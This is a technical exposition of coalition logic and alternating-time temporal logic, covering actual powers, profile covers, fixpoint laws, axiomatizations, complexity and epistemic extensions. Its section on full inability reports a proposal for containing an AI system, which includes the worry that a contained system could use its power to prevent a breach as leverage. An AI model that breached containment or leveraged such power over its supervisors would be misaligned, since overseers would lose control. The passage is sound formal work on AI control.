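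For example, a leaves W open by delegating at the working gate. W is the union of {closed} and {open}, and each of these sets is an actual power of a and b together.

Each further assumption adds one condition. Seriality requires every coalition to have an actual power. Determinism requires every actual power of the grand coalition to contain exactly one state. Independence applies to coalitions C and D with no common member. It requires that, for every actual power X of C and every actual power Y of D, some actual power of C∪D is a subset of X∩Y.

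It would not be enough for X and Y to overlap. Suppose players a and b each have exactly the actual powers {t1, t2} and {t2, t3}, and so do the two players together. The two sets overlap. But if a leaves open {t1, t2} and b leaves open {t2, t3}, the only possible result is t2, and the players together have no actual power inside {t2}.

The hard part of the proof is building a game from the list. Suppose an action of a should leave open exactly X. By decomposition, X is a union of powers of the grand coalition, and each of these powers must result from combining the action with some action of b. But b's actions must also meet requirements, and the same pair of actions may need one result to meet a's requirements and another to meet b's.

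Chen and colleagues solve this with three copies of every action. They assign the results required for a player's copy 1 to its pairs with the other player's copy 2, those for copy 2 to pairs with copy 3, and those for copy 3 to pairs with copy 1. No pair then has to provide results required for both players' actions. With only two copies, the pair formed by a's copy 1 and b's copy 2 would have to provide results for both. They give any other pair of actions a grand-coalition power that lies inside both players' sets, or make the pair unavailable if no such power exists.

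### Three agents and a missing link

With three agents the four conditions are still necessary, but they are no longer sufficient. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with four possible results, t1, t2, u and v:

| Coalition | Actual powers |
|---|---|
| ∅, {b}, {c}, {b, c} | {t1, t2, u, v} |
| {a} | {t1, t2, u}, {t1, t2, v} |
| {a, b} | {t1, t2, u}, {t1}, {t2}, {v} |
| {a, c} | {t1, t2, v}, {t1}, {t2}, {u} |
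| {a, b, c} | {t1, t2}, {t1}, {t2}, {u}, {v} |

This list meets all four conditions, but no game produces it. If one did, the three agents would have a joint action that leaves open exactly {t1, t2}. The part played by a and b must leave open at least t1 and t2, and their only actual power that contains both is {t1, t2, u}. Likewise, the part played by a and c must leave open {t1, t2, v}. Agent a performs the same action in both cases, so that action alone must leave open at least t1, t2, u and v, but a has no such power.

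Inclusion and decomposition relate a coalition only to the coalitions that contain it. They therefore do not ensure that {a, b} and {a, c} agree on what a does, since neither contains the other. This problem cannot arise with only two agents, because two different coalitions then share a member only if one contains the other.

### Keeping the parts of a joint action together

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues used *power profiles* to supply the missing link between different coalitions' actual powers. A profile contains one actual power for every coalition, and a larger coalition's set must lie inside the sets of the smaller coalitions it contains. We can think of a profile as describing one joint action by all the agents, with each set showing what that coalition's part of the action leaves open.

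In the counterexample, no profile can assign {t1, t2} to the grand coalition. Such a profile would have to assign {t1, t2, u} to {a, b} and {t1, t2, v} to {a, c}, so a would need a power that includes both sets.

It is not enough for every power to appear in some profile. If a coalition's action leaves a state open, some way of completing the action must lead there. This is why Chen and colleagues require a *coherent profile cover*, a collection of profiles with two properties:

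- *Coverage*: the sets that the profiles assign to each coalition are exactly its actual powers.
- *Coherence*: take any profile in the collection and any coalition C. Find all the profiles in the collection that agree with this one on C and on every coalition inside C. The union of their grand-coalition sets must be exactly the set that the profile assigns to C.

Their smallest illustration has three agents and two possible results, x and y. Two profiles suffice:

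| Coalition | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, single agents and pairs | {x, y} | {x, y} |
| all three agents | {x} | {y} |

The two profiles agree on any coalition of fewer than three agents and all its subcoalitions, so coherence requires the set {x} ∪ {y} for that coalition, as the table shows. For the grand coalition, each profile agrees only with itself. The cover is therefore coherent. In one game with these powers, each agent has a switch, and the result is x if an even number of switches are up and y if an odd number are. Both results remain possible until the last agent has chosen.

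If there are finitely many profiles, we can search for a cover mechanically by starting with all possible profiles and repeatedly deleting those that fail the coherence test until none fail. The remaining profiles form the largest coherent collection, which Chen and colleagues call the coherent core. A cover exists exactly when the core contains every actual power.

The July theorem holds for any finite number of agents and for the four classes of games that do not require independence. A list of actual powers comes from such a game exactly when it satisfies triviality and liveness, has a coherent profile cover at every state, and meets the conditions for seriality or determinism where these apply.

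Chen and colleagues turn a cover into a game by using paths through the profiles as joint actions. Letting each agent choose a set from a profile would not be enough, because in the case with x and y each agent has the same set in both profiles, so the same joint action would have to lead to both x and y. A path starts at any profile. Each step is labelled with a nonempty coalition E and leads to a profile that agrees with the current one on E and on every coalition inside E. The paths form trees, so there is only one route between any two paths in the same tree. The two paths involve the same action by agent a if every label on that route contains a. The joint actions of a coalition then leave open exactly the right sets, but the game may have infinitely many actions even if there are only a few states.

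### Why independence is harder

In an independent game, agents can always combine their parts of different joint actions. Chen and colleagues express this with abstract indices, each of which stands for a full joint action. For any two indices and any two disjoint coalitions C and D, there must be an index in which C acts as in the first index and D acts as in the second. With this requirement, they characterize the actual powers of all eight classes for any finite number of agents. However, they consider conditions on indices too abstract, because indices are not powers and do not appear in the list of powers.

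The natural translation replaces indices with profiles. For any two profiles in the cover, some profile must agree with the first on C and everything inside C, and with the second on D and everything inside D. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as a case with three agents and two results, u0 and u1, shows:

| Coalition | Profile 0 | Profile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ and single agents | {u0, u1} | {u0, u1} |
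| pairs | {u0} | {u1} |
| all three agents | {u0} | {u1} |

A single agent can only force the outcome to lie in {u0, u1}, while any pair can force whichever of the two outcomes it chooses. The two profiles form a coherent cover and pass the mixing test. For example, if {a, b} should act as in profile 0 and c as in profile 1, profile 0 satisfies both requirements because c has the same set in both profiles.

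Even so, no independent game has these powers. In such a game, the agents could combine their available actions in any way. One combination would lead to u0 and another to u1, and we could turn the first into the second by changing one agent's action at a time. At each change, the other two agents keep their actions, which together leave only one result open, so the result stays the same. The second combination must then also lead to u0, a contradiction.

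If the game need not be independent, three actions per agent are enough. Each agent names 0, 1 or 2, and only six combinations are available. The combinations 000, 111 and 222 lead to u0, and 012, 120 and 201 lead to u1. Any two agents' numbers determine the result, but one agent's number leaves both results open.

The alpha powers in this case do come from an independent game, a majority vote among three voters between u0 and u1. Two voters who agree can force either result, and a single voter can force neither. But if two voters disagree, the third decides, so {u0, u1} is also an actual power of each pair in the vote. No independent game can match the list, because the list omits this power.

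The argument also yields a valid formula of socially friendly coalition logic for three agents:

(¬[{a,b}](⊤; p, ¬p) ∧ ¬[{a,c}](⊤; p, ¬p) ∧ ¬[{b,c}](⊤; p, ¬p)) → (⟨∅⟩p ∨ ⟨∅⟩¬p).

If no two agents can leave the truth of p to the third, then p is settled before anyone acts. This formula is false for the powers in the table if p is true only at u0, even though those powers satisfy all the conditions of the two-agent theorem, including seriality, independence and determinism. An axiom system for three agents therefore needs principles that do not follow from those conditions.

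### Three open questions

Chen and colleagues leave three questions about actual powers open:

1. Is there an intrinsic condition, one that mentions no indices, for the actual powers of independent games with three or more agents?
2. Which lists of actual powers come from games with finite action sets?
3. Can a simpler condition, stated on the powers alone, replace the one about profiles?

The October version of the two-agent paper does not answer these questions. Chen and colleagues note in it that their method does not extend directly to three or more agents. The question about independent games matters most for socially friendly coalition logic, whose standard models are independent.

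For games that need not be independent, a random construction answers the question about finite action sets. Suppose that a list meets the conditions of the July theorem and that each coalition has only finitely many actual powers at a given state, as it must if there are finitely many states. Then finitely many actions suffice at that state:

1. Each agent chooses one of its actual powers and a number from 1 to m.
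2. For every coalition of two or more agents, and every combination of choices by its members, we pick one of the coalition's actual powers at random, once and for all. This is the coalition's label. A single agent's label is the power it chose, and the empty coalition's label is its only power.
3. A joint action by all the agents is available if its labels form a profile in the cover. It can then lead to any state in the grand coalition's label.

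The labels of C and of the coalitions inside it depend only on the choices made by C's members, so by coherence C's action leaves open at most C's label. It leaves open the whole label if the other agents can complete the action to every profile in the cover that agrees with these labels. For each such profile, they can make m separate attempts, one for each number, and each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of producing the right labels. As m grows, the chance that all m attempts fail shrinks exponentially, while the number of completions needed grows only polynomially. For large enough m, some choice of labels therefore provides every completion.

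The construction works by making combinations with the wrong labels unavailable. This is impossible in an independent game, so the question about finite action sets remains open for independent games with three or more agents.

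## From one move to lasting control

A formula of coalition logic can describe only a fixed number of moves. For example, ⟨C⟩⟨C⟩φ means that C can make a move after which it can force φ with a second move. No formula expresses that C can keep φ true forever, or that C can eventually make φ true, with no fixed deadline. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express both. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman first presented it in 1997, and their *Alternating-time temporal logic* (2002) is the standard account.

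### Strategies and plays

A *play* is an infinite sequence of states in which some combination of actions leads from each state to the next. A *memoryless* strategy assigns an agent one available action at each state. A strategy with *perfect recall* assigns an available action to each history, the finite sequence of states so far, so the agent can act differently on different visits to the same state. A joint strategy for C consists of one strategy for each member. Once C has fixed a joint strategy, the other agents' choices determine the play.

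Four operators describe plays:

| Operator | Name | When it is true of a play |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | φ is true at the next state |
| Gφ | always | φ is true now and at every later state |
| Fφ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later state |
| φUψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every state before that |

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, where ψ is a temporal goal, is true at a state if C has a joint strategy that makes ψ hold on every play that can result. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is therefore equivalent to ⟨C⟩φ. In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. The larger language ATL* allows any combination of temporal operators, such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩GFφ, which means that C can make φ true infinitely often.

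The following model has two agents, a and b. At s0 each chooses 0 or 1. If the numbers match, the next state is s1, and if they differ, it is s2. Nothing ever changes again at s1. At s2 agent a alone decides whether to stay or return to s0. The table lists the smallest sets of next states that each coalition can force:

| State | a | b | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | {s1, s2} | {s1, s2} | {s1}, {s2} |
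| s1 | {s1} | {s1} | {s1} |
| s2 | {s0}, {s2} | {s0, s2} | {s0}, {s2} |

Let p be true only at s1 and q only at s0. At s2, a can stay for one move and then return, so the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(X¬q ∧ XXq) is true for agents with perfect recall. It is false for memoryless agents, because a would have to stay every time or return every time. But in ATL, memoryless strategies suffice when agents always know the current state. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) also shows this for its versions of the semantics.

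Agents may also change their plans. At s2, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨a⟩q is true: by staying forever, a always keeps the ability to return. The inner operator lets a choose afresh, even though using that ability would mean abandoning the strategy of staying. (Languages with names for strategies can hold an agent to an earlier choice.)

### The fixpoint laws

Each lasting power unfolds into a condition on the present state and a power over the next one:

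- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUψ))

These are called fixpoint laws because the formula on the left also appears on the right. Let Pre_C(Z) be the set of states from which C can force the next state to lie in Z. By the first law, the set of states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is true solves the equation

Z = (the states where φ is true) ∩ Pre_C(Z).

There may be several solutions, and the right one is the largest. Suppose that φ is true throughout some set Z, and that from every state in Z, C can force the next state to lie in Z. Then, starting anywhere in Z, C can keep φ true forever by choosing a suitable joint action at each state. The states where C has a strategy to keep φ true forever also form such a set, because the rest of the strategy still works after the first move. By the first part of the argument, this set includes all the others.

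The set of states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ is true is the smallest solution of Z = (the states where φ is true) ∪ Pre_C(Z). In the example, for agent a and the goal p, both {s1} and the set of all three states are solutions. The larger one is wrong because it includes s2, from which a cannot force p. From s2, a can stay among the three states forever, but that does not bring the play to s1.

### Running the algorithm

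The laws yield a procedure for finite models. For "eventually", it starts with the states where the goal is true and keeps adding states from which C can force the next state into the set. For "always", it starts with the states where the condition is true and keeps removing those from which C cannot force the next state to stay in the set. In both cases, it stops when the set no longer changes.

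Take agent a and "eventually s1", which is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp:

1. Start with {s1}.
2. At s0, a can only force {s1, s2}, which is not contained in {s1}. At s2, a can force {s0} or {s2}, and neither set is contained in {s1}. No state is added, so the answer is {s1}.

Now take agent a and "never s1", which is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬p:

1. Start with {s0, s2}.
2. At s0, a cannot exclude s1, so s0 drops out. At s2, a can stay, so s2 remains.
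3. From s2, a can still force {s2}. Nothing more drops out, so the answer is {s2}.

So at s0, a can force neither "eventually s1" nor "never s1", while at s2 it can force "never s1" by staying. The same procedure gives the powers of the other coalitions:

| Coalition | Can force "eventually s1" at | Can force "never s1" at |
|---|---|---|
| a | s1 | s2 |
| b | s1 | nowhere |
| a and b | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s2 |

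Agent b cannot force "never s1" even at s2, because a may return to s0 and then happen to match b's number.

### When finitely many rounds are not enough

The procedure must stop if there are finitely many states, but it may have to continue beyond every finite round if there are infinitely many. Suppose b first picks any natural number n, and the play then takes exactly n more moves to reach a goal state. The play always reaches the goal, so even the empty coalition can force "eventually goal" at the start. But round k of the procedure adds only the state k moves from the goal, so the starting state is added only after all the finite rounds.

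"Always" can fail in the same way. Suppose a picks n, and φ then stays true for exactly n more moves. Although a cannot keep φ true forever, a can keep it true for any finite number of moves, so no finite round removes the starting state.

*State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games* (Goranko and Jamroga, 2012) states without restriction that the finite rounds together give the right solutions for "eventually" and "always". This is correct for finite models, but the two examples show that it fails for some infinite ones.

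Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm study the same gap through a game between a verifier, who defends a formula, and a falsifier, who attacks it. In one version, the verifier of an "eventually" formula must announce in advance how many rounds she will take to reach the goal, and the falsifier of an "always" formula must announce how many he will take to expose a violation. In the first example the verifier loses, since b can pick a larger number than the one she announced. In the second the falsifier loses, so the formula counts as true even though φ is certain to fail. Goranko and colleagues prove that this version agrees with standard ATL if every state has only finitely many possible next states. If players may announce infinite ordinals, which they must lower in each round, the game agrees with standard ATL in all models. In the first example the verifier can then announce the first infinite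 ordinal and lower it to n after b's choice.

### A complete axiom system

Valentin Goranko and Govert van Drimmelen proved an axiom system complete in *Complete axiomatization and decidability of alternating-time temporal logic* (2006). It keeps the axioms of coalition logic for single moves and adds two axioms each for "always" and "until":

| Axiom | Role |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ | "Always" solves its equation. |
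| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩θ)) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ) | It is the largest solution. |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUψ)) | "Until" solves its equation. |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩θ)) → θ) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φUψ) → θ) | It is the smallest solution. |

"Eventually φ" needs no separate axioms because it is the same as ⊤Uφ. The prefix ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G means "at every state that any play can reach". The second axiom thus turns the argument about sets into a method of proof. To show that C can keep φ true forever, one finds a condition θ that holds now, that implies φ, and that C can always preserve for one more move. The system also has a rule for inferring ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ from a proof of φ.

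This completeness concerns single formulas. No sound system with finite proofs can derive everything that follows from infinitely many premises. For example, the premises ⟨⟨N⟩⟩Fp, ¬p, ¬⟨N⟩p, ¬⟨N⟩⟨N⟩p and so on cannot all be true, because a play that reaches p does so after a finite number of moves. But any finite number of them can be true together, so a finite proof, which uses only finitely many premises, cannot derive the contradiction.

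*The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) gives fixpoint laws and a complete axiom system for a stronger language, and proves it decidable. In this language, a formula assigns a temporal goal to each coalition. The formula is true if all the agents have one joint strategy in which each coalition's part guarantees that coalition's goal. At s2 in the example, a can force "never s1", and a and b together can force "eventually s1", but no single joint strategy achieves both.

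### What the longer view costs

| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL*, perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman established the model-checking results for ATL and ATL*. Model checking ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be large, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions at every state.

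Model checking for ATL* is much harder because a strategy may need to track progress towards a complicated goal. The standard method translates the goal into an automaton that reads the play and records this progress. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal, and the algorithm then solves a game played on the model and the automaton together.

In *Complexity and Expressivity of Branching- and Alternating-Time Temporal Logics with Finitely Many Variables*, Rybakov and Shkatov (2018) proved that satisfiability does not become easier when formulas contain few propositional letters, or even just one. This matters because specifications in practice often use only two or three. Their method replaces each letter with a formula that uses a single shared letter to describe a distinctive pattern of later states. Only formulas without any letters are easy, because each of them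 is equivalent to ⊤ or ⊥.

### Dropping the three assumptions over time

Standard ATL inherits seriality, independence and determinism from coalition logic. Chen and colleagues report that Ju, Ågotnes, Li and Lorini (2026) extended the eight one-step logics to the language of ATL. The definitions of the one-step models show which laws depend on these three properties.

Without seriality, plays can end. Suppose that a finished play counts as a complete play, and that the game ends at a state where φ is true. Then φ is true at every remaining state, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is true. But nobody can act, so ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is false, and the law for "always" fails. A corrected law is

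⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ (⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ∨ ¬⟨∅⟩⊤),

where ¬⟨∅⟩⊤ means that the game is over. The laws for "eventually" and "until" need no change.

Without independence, the members of a coalition cannot always combine their separate strategies, so a joint strategy has to assign an available *joint* action to each state. All three fixpoint laws still hold under this definition, because the argument for them uses only one joint action at a time. Superadditivity still fails. If the two people compete for the last free chair in every round, the first can ensure that they sit in it from the next round on, and the second can ensure that the first never sits in it.

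The fixpoint laws also hold without determinism, but the grand coalition can no longer bring about every possible play. Suppose a coin toss, rather than the agents' numbers, decides between s1 and s2 at s0. A play that never reaches s1 is still possible, but a and b together cannot force one from s0. Standard ATL rules this out because ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩Gφ is valid there.

### Powers over whole plays

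In ATL, the one-step case determines which patterns of lasting power can come from a game. Goranko and Jamroga describe the powers in ATL with three effectivity functions, for "next", "always" and "until". The functions for "always" and "until" follow from the one for "next" through the fixpoint equations. A triple of functions therefore comes from a game exactly when the "next" function is truly playable and the other two are the appropriate solutions of their equations.

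ATL* has infinitely many kinds of temporal goal, so a separate effectivity function for each would be unwieldy. Goranko and Jamroga use *path effectivity*, a single function that lists the sets of plays each coalition can force. A coalition C can force a set of plays, called a power of C, if some joint strategy of C guarantees that the play belongs to it. This function covers every temporal goal because ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at a state exactly when C can force the set of plays that start at that state and satisfy γ.

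In one example, two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and the result moves a token around a triangular board. Neither player can force the token to reach a particular new position, but each can keep it away from one position forever. Together they control every move, so with perfect recall they can steer the token through any sequence of positions. Without memory, they must make the same move each time the token returns to a position, so the sequence soon repeats.

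The conditions for one-step powers, restated for sets of plays, are not enough. Take two states, s and t, and let every sequence of them that begins with s be a possible play. Suppose that

- a can force the set of plays that eventually visit t, and the sets that include it, but nothing else;
- b and the empty coalition can force only the set of all plays;
- a and b together can force any single play.

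All the conditions of true playability hold, but no game has these powers. If a had a strategy that guaranteed a visit to t, the resulting plays would form a tree with at most two branches at each point. If the visit could take arbitrarily long, we could keep following a branch on which delays of any length remained possible, giving a play that never visits t. So there must be some n such that every resulting play visits t within n moves. But then a can also force the smaller set of all plays that visit t within n moves, which is not on the list.

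The missing condition is *limit closure*. A set of plays is limit closed if it contains every play whose finite beginnings are each the beginning of some play in the set. The set of plays consistent with a strategy is always limit closed, because a strategy restricts a play only one move at a time. The set of plays that eventually visit t is not limit closed, because it contains plays that remain at s for arbitrarily long finite times but not the play that remains there forever.

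Goranko and Jamroga prove representation theorems for both kinds of strategy. For memoryless strategies, two conditions join the play versions of true playability:

- Every power must include a power that consists of all plays allowed by some fixed rule about which states may follow which.
- A coalition must be able to combine such rules, following one at some states and another at others.

The set of all possible plays must also come from such a rule. For perfect recall, the rules may depend on the whole history.

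The theorem for perfect recall needs a further condition if the game is to have the same states as the list of powers. Suppose again that there are two states, and that a chooses the next state on odd-numbered moves and b on even-numbered moves. The resulting powers are playable and follow history-dependent rules. But in a concurrent game model, an agent has the same one-step powers each time the play returns to a state. Since a can choose the next state on the first move from either state, a could choose it on every move, contrary to the assumption. We must therefore either require that powers after a history depend only on its last state, or treat histories as the states of the game.

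The theorems concern alpha powers in standard games, where every player sees the current state. Goranko and Jamroga discuss games with partial information but leave open exactly which powers over plays can arise in them.

### Being unable to settle the matter

At s0 in the example, a can force neither "eventually s1" nor its negation. This is a temporal case of full inability, which Wang writes for a single move as

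FI_C φ = ¬⟨C⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨C⟩¬φ.

Any formula containing FI_C can therefore be rewritten without it, so the operator adds no expressivity to coalition logic. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026) had already introduced a similarly definable operator for ¬⟨C⟩φ alone. Writing out FI_C copies φ, so the formula can double in length with each nested operator. Wang avoids this growth by storing repeated parts only once, and satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

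If C is fully unable with respect to sets of outcomes X and Z, with X contained in Z, it is also fully unable with respect to every set Y between them. If C could force Y, it could force Z, and if it could force the complement of Y, it could force the complement of X.

Wang suggests that containing an AI system should require full inability, meaning that the system can force neither a breach nor the absence of one. The second condition is included because the system could use the power to prevent a breach as leverage. But a system that can guarantee no breach by doing nothing would fail this test. Wang also warns that full inability does not ensure a safe outcome by itself, and recommends combining it with powers for trusted supervisors.

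For a temporal goal Φ, Wang defines full inability as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩Φ ∧ ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩¬Φ, and leaves open whether it has a fixpoint characterization. For "always" and "eventually", the laws above already provide one. With Φ = Gφ, the two parts are ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ and ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F¬φ. The negation of a largest solution is a smallest solution of the negated equation, and vice versa:

- ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ gives the smallest Z such that Z ↔ ¬φ ∨ ¬⟨C⟩¬Z.
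- ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F¬φ gives the largest Z such that Z ↔ φ ∧ ¬⟨C⟩¬Z.

Full inability means that both inabilities hold. In the example, a cannot force "never s1" at s0 or s1, and cannot force "eventually s1" at s0 or s2, so it is fully unable only at s0.

Full inability has no unfolding law of its own, meaning a law that determines it from φ and from full inability at later states. In the example, a is fully unable at s0 but not at s1 or s2. If we change the model so that s2 always leads to s1, a can force "eventually s1" everywhere and is fully unable nowhere. Yet everything relevant to a one-step law at s0 stays the same: p has the same truth values, a has the same powers over the next state, and a is still not fully unable at s1 or s2. The reason a is not fully unable at s2 has changed, since a could previously force "never s1" there and can now force "eventually s1". Placing this difference further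 in the future rules out laws that cover any fixed number of moves.

One of three remaining questions concerns "until". The negation of φUψ is a "release" goal, which requires ψ to stay false up to and including the first state where φ is false, or forever if there is no such state. Release has a fixpoint law too, but Goranko and colleagues note that it was not among ATL's original operators. François Laroussinie, Nicolas Markey and Ghassan Oreiby proved in 2008 that the original operators cannot express it. Full inability about "until" goals may therefore add expressivity to the original language, though it adds none once the language includes release.

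Another question is which axioms govern full inability when it is the only operator for power. Such a language is less expressive than coalition logic. If only one next state is possible, every coalition can force whatever is true there, so FI_C φ is false for every C and φ. The language therefore cannot express whether p will be true next, which coalition logic expresses as ⟨∅⟩p.

The third question is about agents with partial information. The fixpoint laws for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ can fail for such agents, so we can no longer rely on them to express the two parts of full inability as fixpoints.

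## Adding statements about what agents know

Coalition logic and ATL describe what agents can do, but not what they know. Epistemic logic, the modal logic of knowledge, represents what each agent knows by specifying which states the agent cannot tell apart. Combining the two kinds of logic takes little more than putting their operators into one language, but it is harder to decide how knowledge should limit power and whether agents know the strategies that others are following.

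### Individual, distributed and common knowledge

The models gain a relation ~_i for each agent i, where s ~_i t means that i cannot tell state s from state t. This is an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into classes whose members look the same to i. The formula K_iφ, read "i knows that φ", is true at s if φ is true at every state that i cannot tell from s.

Two clerks, a and b, each hold a slip with a digit, 0 or 1. A safe has two buttons, "same" and "different", and opens if a presses the one that describes the two digits. Only a can reach the buttons. At each move, b can show their slip to a or wait. The starting states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a's digit first. At the start each clerk sees only their own digit, so a cannot tell 00 from 01 or 10 from 11, and b cannot tell 00 from 10 or 01 from 11. Once b has shown the slip, a sees both digits, but b never learns a's digit.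 Let p mean that the digits are the same, and q that at least one of them is 0.

| Operator | Kind of knowledge | φ must be true at |
|---|---|---|
| K_iφ | individual | every state that i cannot tell from s |
| EK_Cφ | everybody in C knows | every state that some member of C cannot tell from s |
| DK_Cφ | distributed in C | every state that no member of C can tell from s |
| CK_Cφ | common in C | every state that a chain of such confusions by members of C can reach from s |

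At 00, a knows q, because a's own digit is 0. Neither clerk knows p, but p is distributed knowledge, because 00 is the only starting state that neither clerk can rule out.

Everybody knows q at 00, since b also sees a 0, but q is not common knowledge. Clerk a considers 01 possible, and at 01 b would consider 11 possible, where q is false. So a does not know that b knows q. Chains of such possibilities connect all four starting states, so a statement about the digits is common knowledge only if it is true at all four. If somebody announced q to both clerks, they would rule out 11, and q would become common knowledge.

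### Knowledge about power and power over knowledge

The order of the operators matters in the combined language:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| K_i⟨C⟩φ | i knows that C can force φ. |
| ⟨C⟩K_iφ | C can bring it about that i knows φ. |
| K_iφ → ⟨i⟩K_jφ | If i knows φ, i can let j know it. |
| CK_Cφ → ⟨C⟩ψ | Common knowledge of φ is enough for C to force ψ. |
| ⟨C⟩ψ → DK_Cφ | C can force ψ only if φ is distributed knowledge in C. |
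| DK_Cφ → ⟨C⟩EK_Cφ | C can turn distributed knowledge into something all its members know. |

The last four are examples from *Coalition Logic with Individual, Distributed and Common Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Alechina 2015). They are true in some systems and false in others. In the example, the last one fails at 00 for p, because a cannot let b know that the digits are the same.

At 00, ⟨b⟩K_a p is true, since b can show the slip. But K_b⟨b⟩K_a p is false, because as far as b can tell, the state may be 10, where p is false and a therefore cannot come to know it. Agent b knows only that showing the slip will let a find out whether p is true.

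Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, had already added knowledge operators to ATL. Their alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL) can also describe knowledge gained over several moves. Suppose agent 1 knows p and q→r, and agent 2 knows p→q. Then r is distributed knowledge, because it follows from what the two agents know together. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that p, agent 2 replies that p→q, and agent 1 adds that q→r, both know r, so the agents can force "eventually everybody knows r".

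Some plausible principles are too strong. To say that opening a safe requires knowing its code, van der Hoek and Wooldridge prefer ⟨i⟩(open) → K_i(code), which concerns only the next move, to ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F(open) → K_i(code). The second formula fails for an agent who will learn the code tomorrow, since that agent can eventually open the safe without knowing the code today. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge also reject the principle that whatever an agent knows, it will always know. If an agent knows that it does not know p, this principle would prevent it from ever learning p.

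Model checking is P-complete for ATEL, as it is for ATL, because the algorithm handles a knowledge operator just by looking up which states an agent cannot tell apart.

### Complete axioms without a bridge

Ågotnes and Alechina combine the axioms of coalition logic with the standard principles for knowledge:

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K_i(φ→ψ) → (K_iφ→K_iψ) | Agents know what follows from their knowledge. |
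| K_iφ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true. |
| K_iφ → K_iK_iφ | Agents know what they know. |
| ¬K_iφ → K_i¬K_iφ | Agents know what they do not know. |
| DK_{i}φ ↔ K_iφ | A single agent's distributed knowledge is its own knowledge. |
| DK_Cφ → DK_Dφ, if D includes C | A larger group has at least as much distributed knowledge. |
| CK_Cφ → EK_C(φ ∧ CK_Cφ) | If φ is common knowledge, everybody knows φ and knows that it is common knowledge. |
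| from ψ → EK_C(φ∧ψ), infer ψ → CK_Cφ | A condition is enough for common knowledge of φ if, whenever it holds, everybody knows both φ and the condition. |

DK_C also obeys the first four laws, and agents know every formula provable in the system. The two principles for common knowledge have the same form as those for "always" in ATL, because common knowledge of φ is the largest solution of Z ↔ EK_C(φ∧Z).

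Ågotnes and Alechina prove completeness for three languages that have individual knowledge and add common knowledge, distributed knowledge or both. No axiom connects knowledge with power, because the models can combine any effectivity functions with any indistinguishability relations. An agent may therefore have different powers at two states that look the same to it.

It does not follow automatically that the joint system is complete. General theorems about combining modal logics assume that an operator true of φ and of ψ is also true of φ∧ψ. This fails for ⟨C⟩, as matching pennies shows. The proof instead builds a model for each formula φ that the axioms do not refute:

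1. The states are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, and agent i cannot tell two of them apart if they contain the same formulas beginning with K_i. A coalition C other than N can force X at s if s contains some ⟨C⟩ψ such that every state containing ψ is in X. Maximality then gives the powers of N.
2. This model has two possible defects. It is infinite, so its effectivity functions may not be truly playable. And a state may contain ψ, EK_Cψ, EK_CEK_Cψ and so on together with ¬CK_Cψ, because a finite proof cannot use infinitely many premises.
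3. Grouping the states by a finite stock of formulas relevant to φ, as for coalition logic, makes the model finite and removes both defects. Each group now has a finite description, so a single formula χ can describe all the groups from which every chain of confusions stays where ψ is true. The axioms prove χ → EK_C(ψ∧χ), and the rule for common knowledge gives χ → CK_Cψ.

Distributed knowledge requires one more step, which Ågotnes and Alechina set out in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*. The finite model has a separate relation for each coalition's distributed knowledge, and this relation may distinguish states that no member can tell apart. For example, the model might have only two states, "same" and "different", which neither clerk can tell apart but the two together can. This cannot happen in a real model, because two agents who both confuse the same two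 states cannot distinguish them by pooling their information.

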